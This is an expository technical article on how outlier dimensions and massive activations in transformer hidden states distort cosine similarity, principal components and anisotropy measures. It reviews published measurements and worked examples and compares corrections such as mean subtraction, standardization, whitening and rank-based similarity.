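# How outlier dimensions distort similarity measures and interpretability tools for neural networks

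## Outlier dimensions and why measurement depends on them

Outlier dimensions are coordinates of a neural network's internal state whose values are far larger, or vary far more, than those of the other coordinates. Most transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have them, usually only a handful among hundreds or thousands of coordinates. They can distort measurements of a network's internal states because nearly all the usual tools sum over coordinates. These tools include scores for how similar two states are, classifiers that take states as input, and methods that break states into interpretable parts. A few very large terms can dominate such a sum, so that the result reflects little besides those few coordinates.

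### The residual stream and its statistics

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Every layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running sum is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one depth is a hidden state, and each number in a hidden state is an activation. A hidden state has d coordinates, where d is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

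A layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither takes in the raw hidden state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update in recent models as

new h = h + F(RMSNorm(h)), with RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖,

where F is the block and ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. Every hidden state thus has the same length by the time it reaches the block. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm instead. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the token's d coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate.

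Neither operation removes an outlier from the residual stream, because each acts only on the copy that goes into the block. Within that copy, an outlier causes the other coordinates to shrink. If one of 4,096 coordinates is 2,622 and another is 0.2, RMSNorm reduces the 0.2 to less than 0.005.

Layer normalization works across the coordinates of one token, while the statistics that define outliers are computed across tokens for each coordinate. A researcher runs the model over a corpus, collects the hidden states at one layer, and computes each coordinate's mean (the average over all tokens) and variance (the average squared deviation from that mean). LayerNorm can set the average within every token to zero and still leave some coordinate with a mean far from zero over the corpus. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, and the total variance is the sum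 of all d variances.

### Three forms of outlier

An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose mean or variance is far larger than that of the others. There is no agreed threshold for "far larger", but this matters less for measurement than how the coordinate stands out, which can happen in three ways. A mean offset is a large value that is nearly constant on all tokens. A high-variance dimension varies from token to token far more than the other coordinates do. A massive activation is a huge value on only a few tokens, often the first. The table gives invented activations for six tokens, with an ordinary coordinate for comparison.

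| Token | Ordinary | Mean offset | High variance | Massive activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first in the text) | 1 | 50 | 20 | 600 |
| 2 | −1 | 51 | −20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 49 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 50 | −10 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | 51 | −20 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 49 | 20 | −1 |
| **Mean** | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| **Variance** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 300 | 50,001 |
| **Variance without token 1** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 264 | 0.8 |

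Subtracting the mean reduces the offset column to about the size of the ordinary one. It has no effect on the high-variance column. It makes the massive-activation column worse in one respect, because the mean of 100 comes entirely from the first token, and subtracting it moves the other five tokens to around −100. Leaving out the first token fixes the massive-activation column completely but does not change the offset or the high variance in the other two.

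In *All Bark and No Bite*, an early study of similarity scores, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) distinguished offset from variance. They pointed out that a coordinate with a large constant value raises every score by about the same amount, so differences between scores still come from the other coordinates. A coordinate with a mean near zero and huge variance has little effect on the average score but controls the differences. They call the few coordinates that dominate such scores "rogue dimensions". The ones they found have means far from zero and also vary a great deal, so a single coordinate in a real model can have both a large offset and high variance.

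*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "massive activation" and gave it a working definition as a value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. Such a value occurs at one token and one coordinate, whereas most earlier work on outliers studied whole coordinates. To test whether the two kinds of outlier coincide, Sun and colleagues applied an older criterion, under which a coordinate is an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6 on a good share of tokens and layers. They found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. The same model can thus have different kinds of outlier in different places, and correcting for one may not remove the other.

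### How large they get

Timkey and van Schijndel found that coordinate 667 has a mean of 180.0 in the final layer of XLNet, a 2019 language model whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. The other coordinates average −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. Coordinate 667 therefore accounts for roughly 98.6% of the squared length of a typical hidden state.

In LLaMA2-7B, the extreme values appear at only a few tokens. In the hidden state that Sun, Chen and colleagues tabulated, the largest activation is 2,622 and the median is 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at a middle layer, of which at most four are massive. These occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest activation averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so it is nearly constant where it appears.

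Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) applied the same definition to a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Gemma-3's activations exceed 65,536, the ceiling of the common 16-bit number format, which has caused numerical failures. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations when its input began with a start-of-text token, so the phenomenon is common but not universal.

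Comparisons between models depend on which tokens are included. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports maximum activations of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Yet *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) singles out Llama-3-8B as an extreme case, with very large activations at the start-of-text token in almost all layers. The results probably differ because Li and Subramani collected activations only at particular words in each sentence (nouns, verbs and adjectives), which excluded the start-of-text token. Their low figures for Llama are accurate for those words but would mislead anyone who includes every position.

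It is surprising that such large values occur in single coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that every block mixes the coordinates freely as it reads and writes them, so a large signal should point in an arbitrary direction and spread over all of them. A signal of length 180 in XLNet would then put about 6.5 into each of the 768 coordinates. Because outliers are basis-aligned, meaning that they lie along single coordinates, Elhage and colleagues suspect that the cause is the Adam optimizer, which scales the update of each weight separately during training. Early feed-forward blocks write massive activations into a few tokens, which then serve as attention sinks, tokens that draw a large part of the attention regardless of their meaning. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large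 Language Models*, trace the appearance of massive activations to a single input coordinate of one such block.

### The first principal component

Much of the evidence on outliers uses principal components. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which the mean-centered hidden states vary most. It is the unit vector v that maximizes vᵀCv, where C is the d-by-d covariance matrix of the hidden states. Its share of variance, w₁, is the variance along PC1 divided by the total variance.

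Suppose one coordinate has variance V and the total variance is T. PC1 is the direction of greatest variance, so its variance is at least V and its share of the total, w₁, is at least V/T. If V/T exceeds one half, the squared cosine of the angle between PC1 and the coordinate's axis is also at least V/T. PC1 therefore approaches that axis as V/T approaches 1.

In the table above, the massive-activation column accounts for 99.4% of the total variance. PC1 lies about 2 degrees from that column's axis and explains 99.6% of the variance. When the first token is excluded, PC1 rotates by nearly 90 degrees, to within 4 degrees of the high-variance coordinate's axis, and still explains more than 99% of the variance. The mean offset does not affect PC1 in either case, because subtracting the mean removes it.

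That last point changes when the mean is not subtracted. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a bound for this case that depends only on the lengths of the token vectors. If the first token has squared length M and the squared lengths of the others add up to R, the leading direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first token is 100 times as long as each of 127 others, that share is at least 98.7%, whatever the others contain. An intervention in Llama-3-8B supported this explanation. With the first feed-forward block's contribution to the start-of-text token removed, the token stayed at a normal length and the concentration in one direction did not develop.

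Real models come close to these extremes. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured PC1's share of the variance at the middle layer of ten models. It was 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 97.0% in GPT-2 and 70.0% in Gemma-2-9B, the lowest in their table. Li and Subramani's figures are consistent with this. In models with very large middle-layer activations, one or two components were enough to reach 50 to 90% of the variance, while models without such activations needed hundreds.

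A measured share of variance depends on which token positions are included and which layer is measured. Leaving out the first position cut PC1's share in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the same step left it at 99.7%, so the dominant variance must come from other positions as well. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a share of 93 to 94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. This drop agrees with the finding in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that late blocks cancel massive activations by adding values of the opposite sign.

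Input length also affects how dominant an outlier appears, because a spike that occurs only on the first token makes up a smaller fraction of a longer text. If that spike is 2,500 and the model's 4,095 other coordinates each have a variance of 0.25, the spike's coordinate holds 98% of the total variance in texts of 128 tokens, but 60% in texts of 4,096. Delisle and Tan found a similar decline in Pythia-160M, where PC1's share was 88% with inputs of 128 tokens, 67% with 512, and 33% with 2,049, although the longest inputs also differed in packing several documents together. Two laboratories could therefore study the same layer of the same model and disagree about how dominant its outliers are without either having made a mistake.

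### Sums in which the large terms win

Three quantities underlie most of the tools for comparing and interpreting hidden states. For vectors x and y with coordinates xᵢ and yᵢ they are

- the dot product, Σ xᵢyᵢ;
- the squared distance, Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²;
- the squared error of a reconstruction x̂, Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

Each of these measures is an unweighted sum over coordinates, so it ignores what each coordinate is for. The same effect occurs in ordinary data. If we describe people by their age in years and income in dollars, then compute distances between them, age hardly affects the result. It would matter even less if income were in cents.

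Different types of outlier distort different similarity measures, as tokens 2 and 3 in the table show. Their dot product is 2,299, to which the mean offset contributes 2,499, the high-variance coordinate −200, and the ordinary coordinate nothing. In their squared distance of 906, the offset nearly cancels and contributes 4, while the high-variance coordinate contributes 900. Between tokens 1 and 2, the massive activation accounts for 360,000 of the squared distance of 361,605.

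Squared error behaves the same way. A reconstruction of the whole table that copies the massive-activation column exactly and fills every other column with its mean explains 99.4% of the variance by the usual measure. Yet the only differences it preserves among tokens 2 to 6 are small variations between −1 and 1 in the massive-activation column.

Rotating the coordinate system would not remove the distortion, because rotation preserves dot products, distances and squared errors. A rotation could spread an outlier evenly over all coordinates, so that none looked unusual, without changing any of these scores. The distortion comes from the dominant direction. When that direction lines up with a coordinate axis, the outlier is easy to find and delete.

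This matters because a coordinate's size is not a reliable guide to its importance. The weights that follow a hidden state can shrink a large coordinate's contribution to almost nothing or magnify a small one, and the three sums don't include those weights. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in four language models and measured how much the predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the similarity scores were not the ones that affected the predictions most.

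## How a few dimensions control cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two hidden states. It divides their dot product by the product of their lengths, so the score depends only on the angle between them. A score of 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. An outlier coordinate that is very large in both vectors still largely determines the score, because it makes up most of their lengths as well as most of the dot product.

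### Splitting the score by coordinate

The cosine of hidden states x and y is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(x, y) = Σ cᵢ, with cᵢ = xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

Timkey and van Schijndel call cᵢ the contribution of coordinate i. Following Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), they define a layer's anisotropy as the average cosine over many random pairs of tokens. The average of cᵢ over the same pairs is coordinate i's part of the anisotropy. If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, the anisotropy would be zero, and in 768 dimensions about 95% of individual pairs would have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07.

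The two tokens in a random pair are independent, so the average of cᵢ, coordinate i's contribution to their cosine similarity, equals the square of the average of xᵢ/‖x‖. A coordinate whose scaled values average zero therefore adds nothing to anisotropy, even if it varies widely. The squares add up to the average cosine, which is also the squared length of the average hidden state after each state is scaled to length 1. A high average cosine therefore always means that the hidden states share an offset. Only the separate contributions show whether that offset lies in one coordinate or in hundreds.

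### A worked example

Suppose each token's hidden state has 768 coordinates, of which 767 are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and the last is always 30. The hidden states of two tokens then share only the constant. Their dot product is about 30² = 900, and each has a squared length of about 900 + 767 = 1,667, so their cosine similarity is about 900/1,667 = 0.54. Without the constant it would be about 0.

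Now let the last coordinate range from 20 to 40. If it is 20 for both tokens, the cosine is about 400/1,167 = 0.34. If it is 40 for both, the cosine is about 1,600/2,367 = 0.68. Random variation in all the other coordinates together typically changes the cosine by only about 0.02.

The table compares the two cases. In the right-hand column, each token's last coordinate is equally likely to take any value between 20 and 40. "Explained" means the squared correlation (r²) between the score from all 768 coordinates and the score without the last one.

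| | Last coordinate fixed at 30 | Last coordinate between 20 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Variance in cosine explained by the other 767 | 77% | 5% |
| Variance in squared distance explained by the other 767 | 100% | 50% |

The average cosine is nearly the same in both columns, but the differences between pairs come mostly from the 767 ordinary coordinates in the left column and almost entirely from one coordinate in the right column. The level of cosine is therefore a separate issue from its variability, which matters to anyone who ranks pairs or looks for nearest neighbors. The level matters to someone who reads 0.9 as "very similar" without checking what unrelated tokens score.

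Even a constant distorts cosine similarity somewhat, because it makes the cosine depend on the length of the rest of each vector. This is why the left-hand figure is 77% and not 100%.

In this example, the outlier coordinate distorts distance less than cosine similarity, because subtracting one vector from the other cancels the shared offset of 30 and leaves only the coordinate's variation around it. The dot product in cosine similarity multiplies that variation by the offset.

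### Measurements in four language models

Timkey and van Schijndel applied the decomposition to BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models from 2018 and 2019 with 12 layers and 768 coordinates each. They ran 85,000 tokens from English Wikipedia through the models in sequences of 128 and drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens. To study variability, they removed the coordinates with the largest average contributions, recomputed every cosine, and measured r² between the old and new scores.

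| Model and layer | Average cosine | Largest coordinate's share of it | r² after removing 1 | r² after removing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

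In layer 11 of BERT, cosine similarity computed without the most dominant coordinate explains less than 5% of the variation in the original cosine, even though 767 coordinates remain. In the last layer of XLNet, it explains less than 3%. Deleting that one number from each vector would almost completely change a list of the most similar token pairs. In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word a single fixed vector, no coordinate contributes more than about a tenth of the average cosine, and the cosine after removing one still explains at least 98.7% of the original variation.

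In layer 11 of GPT-2, three coordinates supply 81% of the average cosine, in nearly equal parts. Removing one of them lowers the average by more than a quarter but hardly changes the ranking of pairs, while removing all three changes the ranking a great deal. The effects on the average and on the ranking therefore need separate tests. Timkey and van Schijndel also report results for removing five coordinates, but these match the results for three to the last digit in every layer of every transformer. One of the two columns is probably a copying error, so the figures for removing one coordinate are the safest to use.

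A second version of the test used Euclidean distance and removed the coordinates with the highest variance. In layer 9 of GPT-2, r² was 0.990 after removing one coordinate and 0.002 after removing three. It probably drops so suddenly because several coordinates spike on the same tokens, and any one of them is enough to preserve the pattern of large and small distances. Testing coordinates one at a time can therefore miss outliers that duplicate each other.

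Removing one coordinate affected BERT's distances much less than its cosines. In layer 5, the r² after removal was 0.992 for distance but 0.383 for cosine. This is expected if BERT's main outlier is largely a mean offset with some variation around it, as in the worked example. The published distance figures for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine figures, so they cannot support the claim that XLNet's distances also depend on a single coordinate.

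The outlier coordinates mostly carry information about position and punctuation. When Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of each model's highest-variance coordinate, the values for the first token of the input and the full stop were often far from those of other tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, any two first tokens have an average cosine above 0.99, whatever the words are. Tokens in other positions average 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. Only about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token when inputs are 128 tokens long, but those pairs can account for most of the variance in distance if the first token's vector is many times longer than the others.

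### Revisiting the claims about context

Ethayarajh (2019) used cosine similarity to measure how much a model's representation of a word depends on the sentence around it. He compared BERT and GPT-2 with ELMo, an older recurrent network, using sentences that place the same words in different contexts. His main measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine between a word's hidden states across contexts. A low value suggests that context changes the word's representation a lot.

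Ethayarajh knew that anisotropy would inflate self-similarity. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, for example, a self-similarity of 0.95 is low. He therefore subtracted the average cosine of random words in the same layer from each self-similarity score. After this adjustment, self-similarity fell from layer to layer in all three models and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. He concluded that higher layers are more context-specific and that GPT-2's last layer is almost as context-specific as possible. Words in the same sentence also appeared no more alike in GPT-2 than random words.

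Subtracting the average corrects the level but not the scale. Suppose an outlier coordinate has the same sign on all tokens and makes up a share p of every hidden state's squared length. If s is the cosine computed from the other coordinates, the full cosine is

p + (1 − p)s.

For random words, s is about 0, so the baseline is p, and subtracting it leaves an adjusted score of (1 − p)s. If two occurrences of a word are strongly similar, with s = 0.8, the adjusted score is 0.4 when p = 0.5 but only 0.008 when p = 0.99. An outlier that grows with depth will therefore make self-similarity appear to fall toward zero, even if the other coordinates represent the word equally well in every layer.

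Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analysis on their four transformers after removing the five coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity. Self-similarity was then high in every layer of all four models, including the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Similarity within a sentence, which had differed from model to model, rose steadily with depth in each. These results contradict the claim that the last layers almost lose a word's identity, but Ethayarajh's simpler finding that a word gets different vectors in different contexts still holds. The replication did not include ELMo, so his results for that model remain untested in this respect.

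He also reported that one fixed vector per word could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in that word's hidden states. A figure that low is possible only if the calculation first subtracted each word's mean. That mean is itself the best fixed vector for the word, so the 5% leaves out what such a vector would capture. Without the subtraction, the share would exceed 5%, because when vectors have roughly equal lengths, their leading direction accounts for at least as large a share of their total squared length as their average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of at least 0.15 even between random words in BERT's layers above the embedding layer.

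### A few coordinates or the whole space

Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that anisotropy is an artifact of a few coordinates, not a property of the whole space. They report that after they removed five coordinates, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer. That is a large reduction, though 0.25 is still well above the average of zero expected if the vectors were evenly spread.

Their results include a clear exception in GPT-2's embedding layer, before any attention or feed-forward block. The average cosine there is 0.484, and the largest coordinate supplies only about 5% of it. Removing five coordinates would leave the average above one third. The offset in this layer is spread over many coordinates, but it becomes concentrated in the layers that follow, where the top three supply about two thirds of the average or more.

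Other researchers found that the hidden states form clusters. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) cites work by Cai and colleagues from the same year showing that the space is locally isotropic, meaning that vectors spread much more evenly within a small region than across the whole space. This would explain how a model can represent fine distinctions inside a narrow cone. However, a low average cosine within a cluster is weak evidence of local isotropy if the researcher first subtracts the cluster's mean, because centered vectors have an average dot product of zero no matter how unevenly they spread.

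Rudman and colleagues built *IsoScore* (2021) to measure how evenly variance fills the space, without using cosine. It rotates the data onto its principal components, takes the variance along each, and compares the list of variances with a list in which all are equal. Its steps reduce to a simple ratio. If the n variances are v₁ to vₙ, the score is essentially

(Σ vᵢ)² / (n Σ vᵢ²),

with a small rescaling so that it runs from 0 to 1. Constant offsets have no effect on it. In the worked example, the score is 0.999 when the last coordinate is fixed at 30 and 0.44 when it ranges from 20 to 40, although the average cosine is almost the same. Two researchers could therefore call the same model "anisotropic" and "isotropic" and both be right by their own measure. IsoScore does not settle where the dominant variance lies either, since rotating the data leaves it unchanged.

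Researchers then disputed whether transformers must be anisotropic. An earlier explanation was that training pushes the vectors of rare words in a common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot tested this in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), using models that read characters or bytes and so have no rare words in their input. All of these models had high average cosine similarity in at least one layer. So did most transformers for speech and images, but most convolutional image networks did not. In the speech models, the average was at least 0.2 in every layer.

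Godey and colleagues proposed that models develop a shared offset because it helps them attend sharply, with more of the weight on a few tokens. A transformer computes how much one token attends to another from the dot product of the first token's query vector and the second token's key vector. When Godey and colleagues added the same random vector to all inputs of an untrained block, attention became sharper as that vector grew. They also followed a BERT model through training and found that its average query and average key came to point in the same or opposite directions, which makes the dot products larger in magnitude. The evidence is a correlation, and they acknowledge that they have not shown sharp attention to require anisotropy.

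They also argued that a shared offset does not always explain anisotropy, because in some models the length of the average hidden state did not correlate with the average cosine across layers. This test is weak because the average cosine depends on the size of the offset relative to the length of the hidden states. A layer can have a larger offset and a lower average cosine if the rest of its hidden states has grown more than the offset.

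Machina and Mercer (2024) replied in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, where they found that the larger Pythia models are isotropic. They traced this to the final LayerNorm, which training tunes toward isotropy in these models. This counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every transformer's output is inherently anisotropic, but it is weaker evidence about the layers in between. Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share drops sharply at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, which suggests that a model can be strongly uneven inside and much more even at its output.

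High cosines also occur in models without self-attention, such as ELMo, which Ethayarajh found to be anisotropic. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Its final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics had an average cosine of 0.9999. For the same network's averaged token outputs, the average cosine was 0.453, so the result depends heavily on which internal vector one measures.

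Researchers still disagree about what causes anisotropy. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, connect it to how training strengthens a small set of directions, and suggest that it may help models generalize. Most work on the causes does not measure how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine, so it cannot confirm or refute Timkey and van Schijndel's main point. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025), a small study of keyword spotting, did examine individual coordinates. It found the same kind of rogue dimensions in the speech model wav2vec2, where the average cosine was 0.46.

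In the middle and late layers of the four models that Timkey and van Schijndel analyzed, a few coordinates supply most of the average cosine. An offset across the other coordinates supplies a smaller part in those layers, but nearly all of the average cosine in GPT-2's embedding layer.

### Current language models

High average cosines are still common. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured 5,000 random pairs per layer in 21 models, including the Qwen3 family and SmolLM3. The average cosine exceeded 0.85 in the middle layers of every model, except for a dip to 0.57 in XGLM-4.5B. In most model families it dropped sharply in the last two layers, whereas in GPT-2 it rises toward the end.

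Models with the same average cosine can distribute their variance very differently. Of the models Holmström and colleagues measured, OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 coordinates and an average cosine of 0.99. OPT needs 3,477 principal components to cover 98% of the variance, while Qwen3 needs only two, the smallest number the procedure allows. OPT therefore has a large shared offset with variance spread widely around it, as in the left-hand column of the worked example. Qwen3 also has an offset, but its variance is extremely concentrated, so only in Qwen3 would a ranking of pairs by cosine be likely to depend on one or two directions. Holmström and colleagues did not split the scores by coordinate, so their results don't show whether those directions lie along single coordinates.

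Averaging the hidden states of a text into one vector, a common way to compare sentences or programs, makes the level of cosine still less informative. Mitra and Kumar (2026) show why in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*. If the shared offset has length m and each of the d coordinates has noise with variance σ², the expected cosine between two texts of n tokens each is about

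m² / (m² + σ²d/n).

Averaging token vectors shrinks the noise but leaves the offset unchanged. In the worked example with the coordinate fixed at 30, the cosine between unrelated texts is 0.54 for single tokens, 0.92 for texts of 10 tokens, and 0.99 for texts of 100 tokens. The formula depends on the offset only through its length, so it holds whether the offset is in one coordinate or spread across all of them.

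Mitra and Kumar tested the effect on programs that solve the same problem in four programming languages. In three CodeLlama models and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, differences in token count alone explained 52 to 75% of the variance in how close the other languages appeared to Python. For translated sentence pairs in Mistral-7B, length explained 23% of the variance in cosine for English and French and 33% for English and German. Mitra and Kumar suggest that Python looks artificially central among programming languages because its programs are short. The dependence on length is well supported, but this explanation is not, because their formula implies that shorter texts average away less noise and should have lower cosines.

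*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that concentrated variance harms cosine in practice. Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures on 19 text encoders, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and checked each measure against labeled sentence pairs. In the nine encoders where a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, the best alternative's rank correlation with the labels was on average 0.055 higher than cosine's. In the other ten, the difference was 0.001. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of the variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

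The share of variance in the largest coordinate correlated at 0.95 with how much the alternatives helped, or 0.91 without GPT-2. The average cosine of random pairs correlated less strongly, at 0.69. This fits the difference between level and variability, although the gap between the two correlations narrows when Parupudi compares ranks instead of values.

He then removed the ten leading principal components from each encoder. In the nine uneven encoders, cosine's average correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other measures' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%, so having fewer dimensions does not by itself explain the improvement. In the ten more even encoders, removing the leading components lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, because those components carried useful information.

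## Centering, standardizing, dropping and whitening embeddings

Removing the leading principal components before computing cosine, as Parupudi does, is one of six common corrections for outliers. All six are applied to vectors from a trained model, so none requires retraining. These vectors are usually embeddings, which are hidden states, or averages of them, that represent a word or a text. The corrections differ in which form of outlier they remove and in what a researcher must first estimate from a corpus.

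### Six formulas

In the table, x is an embedding with d coordinates, μ is the mean embedding over a corpus, σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i, C is the covariance matrix, and v₁ to v_D are the first D principal components.

| Correction | New vector | Estimated from a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | x − μ | d means |
| Standardization | (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ in each coordinate | d means, d standard deviations |
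| Deleting coordinates | x with chosen coordinates set to 0 | which coordinates to delete |
| All-but-the-top | (x − μ) − Σⱼ (vⱼᵀ(x − μ)) vⱼ, for j = 1 to D | d means, D components |
| Whitening | W(x − μ), where WᵀW = C⁻¹ | d means, d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances |
| Ranking | rank of each xᵢ among x₁ to x_d | nothing |

Subtracting the mean removes each dimension's offset but leaves its variance unchanged, as the six-token table at the start showed. Standardization also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so a high-variance dimension gets the same weight as any other. This division also enlarges dimensions that hardly vary.

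Massive activations distort the estimated mean and standard deviation. In that table's spike column, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 224, so standardization turns the first token's 600 into 2.2 and the other five values into about −0.45. This reduces the spike, but it also shrinks the differences among the other five tokens in that coordinate to less than 0.01. Leaving the first token out of the estimates preserves those differences, but the first token then needs separate treatment.

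Deleting coordinates works on all three forms of outlier if the outliers are basis-aligned, but it also discards any other information in those coordinates. Choosing which coordinates to delete is a judgment call. Timkey and van Schijndel ranked them by their contribution to cosine similarity. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues took the ten largest in each of 36 languages, 18 different coordinates in total (*Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, 2023).

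Mu and Viswanath (2017) developed the method in *All-but-the-Top* for Word2Vec and GloVe. They found that the mean vector's length was between a sixth and a half of the average length of the word vectors, and that the leading components largely reflected word frequency. The method can remove high variance along any direction, but only along D directions. They suggest D = d/100 as a rule of thumb, which gives about 7 components for 768 coordinates and 41 for 4,096. Their published algorithm differs from the table only in that it projects x instead of x − μ. This leaves a constant −(vⱼᵀμ) along each removed direction, which could be large for an outlier that has both high variance and a mean far from zero.

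Whitening rescales all directions to variance 1. *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2021) factors the covariance matrix as C = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components and Λ holds their variances. It then divides each embedding's coordinate along a component by the square root of that component's variance. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) uses the same formula except for a constant factor, which cancels in cosine similarity.

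Whitening needs far more data than the other corrections. With 768 coordinates it requires estimating 295,296 variances and covariances, and with 4,096 it requires about 8.4 million. If the corpus supplies d embeddings or fewer, C has no inverse. With more embeddings, the estimates of the smallest variances are still the least reliable relative to their size, and whitening magnifies those directions. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) guards against this by drawing up to 100,000 samples and adding 0.001 to every variance in Λ before inverting it.

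Ranking comes from Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*. They noticed that the coordinates of a typical word vector average almost zero, which makes cosine nearly identical to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two vectors' coordinates. A single outlier can dominate a Pearson correlation, so they replaced it with Spearman's, which uses ranks. However large an outlier is, its rank cannot exceed d. One coordinate can contribute at most

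3(d − 1) / (d(d + 1))

to a Spearman correlation (ignoring ties), or about 0.004 when d is 768. Ranking does not subtract means, however. If many coordinates have modest offsets of different sizes, all embeddings share much of the same rank order and still look alike.

### The corrections on one example

Suppose embeddings have five coordinates. Three are ordinary, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the first two of these correlate at 0.6. The fourth is a mean offset, with mean 50 and variance 1. The fifth is a high-variance dimension, with mean 0 and standard deviation 20. No other coordinates correlate. Three invented words have these values:

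| Word | Ordinary 1 | Ordinary 2 | Ordinary 3 | Offset | High variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 2 | −1 | 51 | 20 |
| dog | 2 | 1 | −1 | 51 | −20 |
| car | −2 | −1 | 1 | 49 | 20 |

"Cat" resembles "dog" and is nearly the opposite of "car" in the ordinary coordinates, but it matches "car" in the high-variance coordinate. The next table gives the cosine after each correction, except for ranking, where it gives the Spearman correlation.

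| Correction | cat and dog | cat and car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Mean subtraction | −0.97 | 0.97 |
| Deleting the offset coordinate only | −0.97 | 0.97 |
| Deleting both outlier coordinates | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| Standardization | 0.63 | −0.63 |
| All-but-the-top, D = 1 | 0.86 | −0.86 |
| Whitening | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| Ranking | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Mean subtraction makes the problem worse here. It removes the offset that had kept every cosine high, and the high-variance coordinate then makes up 400 of each vector's squared length of 407. Deleting only the coordinate that contributes most to the average cosine has the same effect.

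Whitening ranks the words correctly but gives "cat" and "dog" a lower score than standardization does. The two words differ in which of the first two coordinates is larger, and these coordinates usually rise and fall together. Whitening magnifies this unusual difference. The covariance matrix cannot show whether the difference is noise or a real distinction between the words.

Ranking fails because the example has so few coordinates. With d = 5, one coordinate can contribute up to 0.4 to the score, a hundred times as much as with d = 768.

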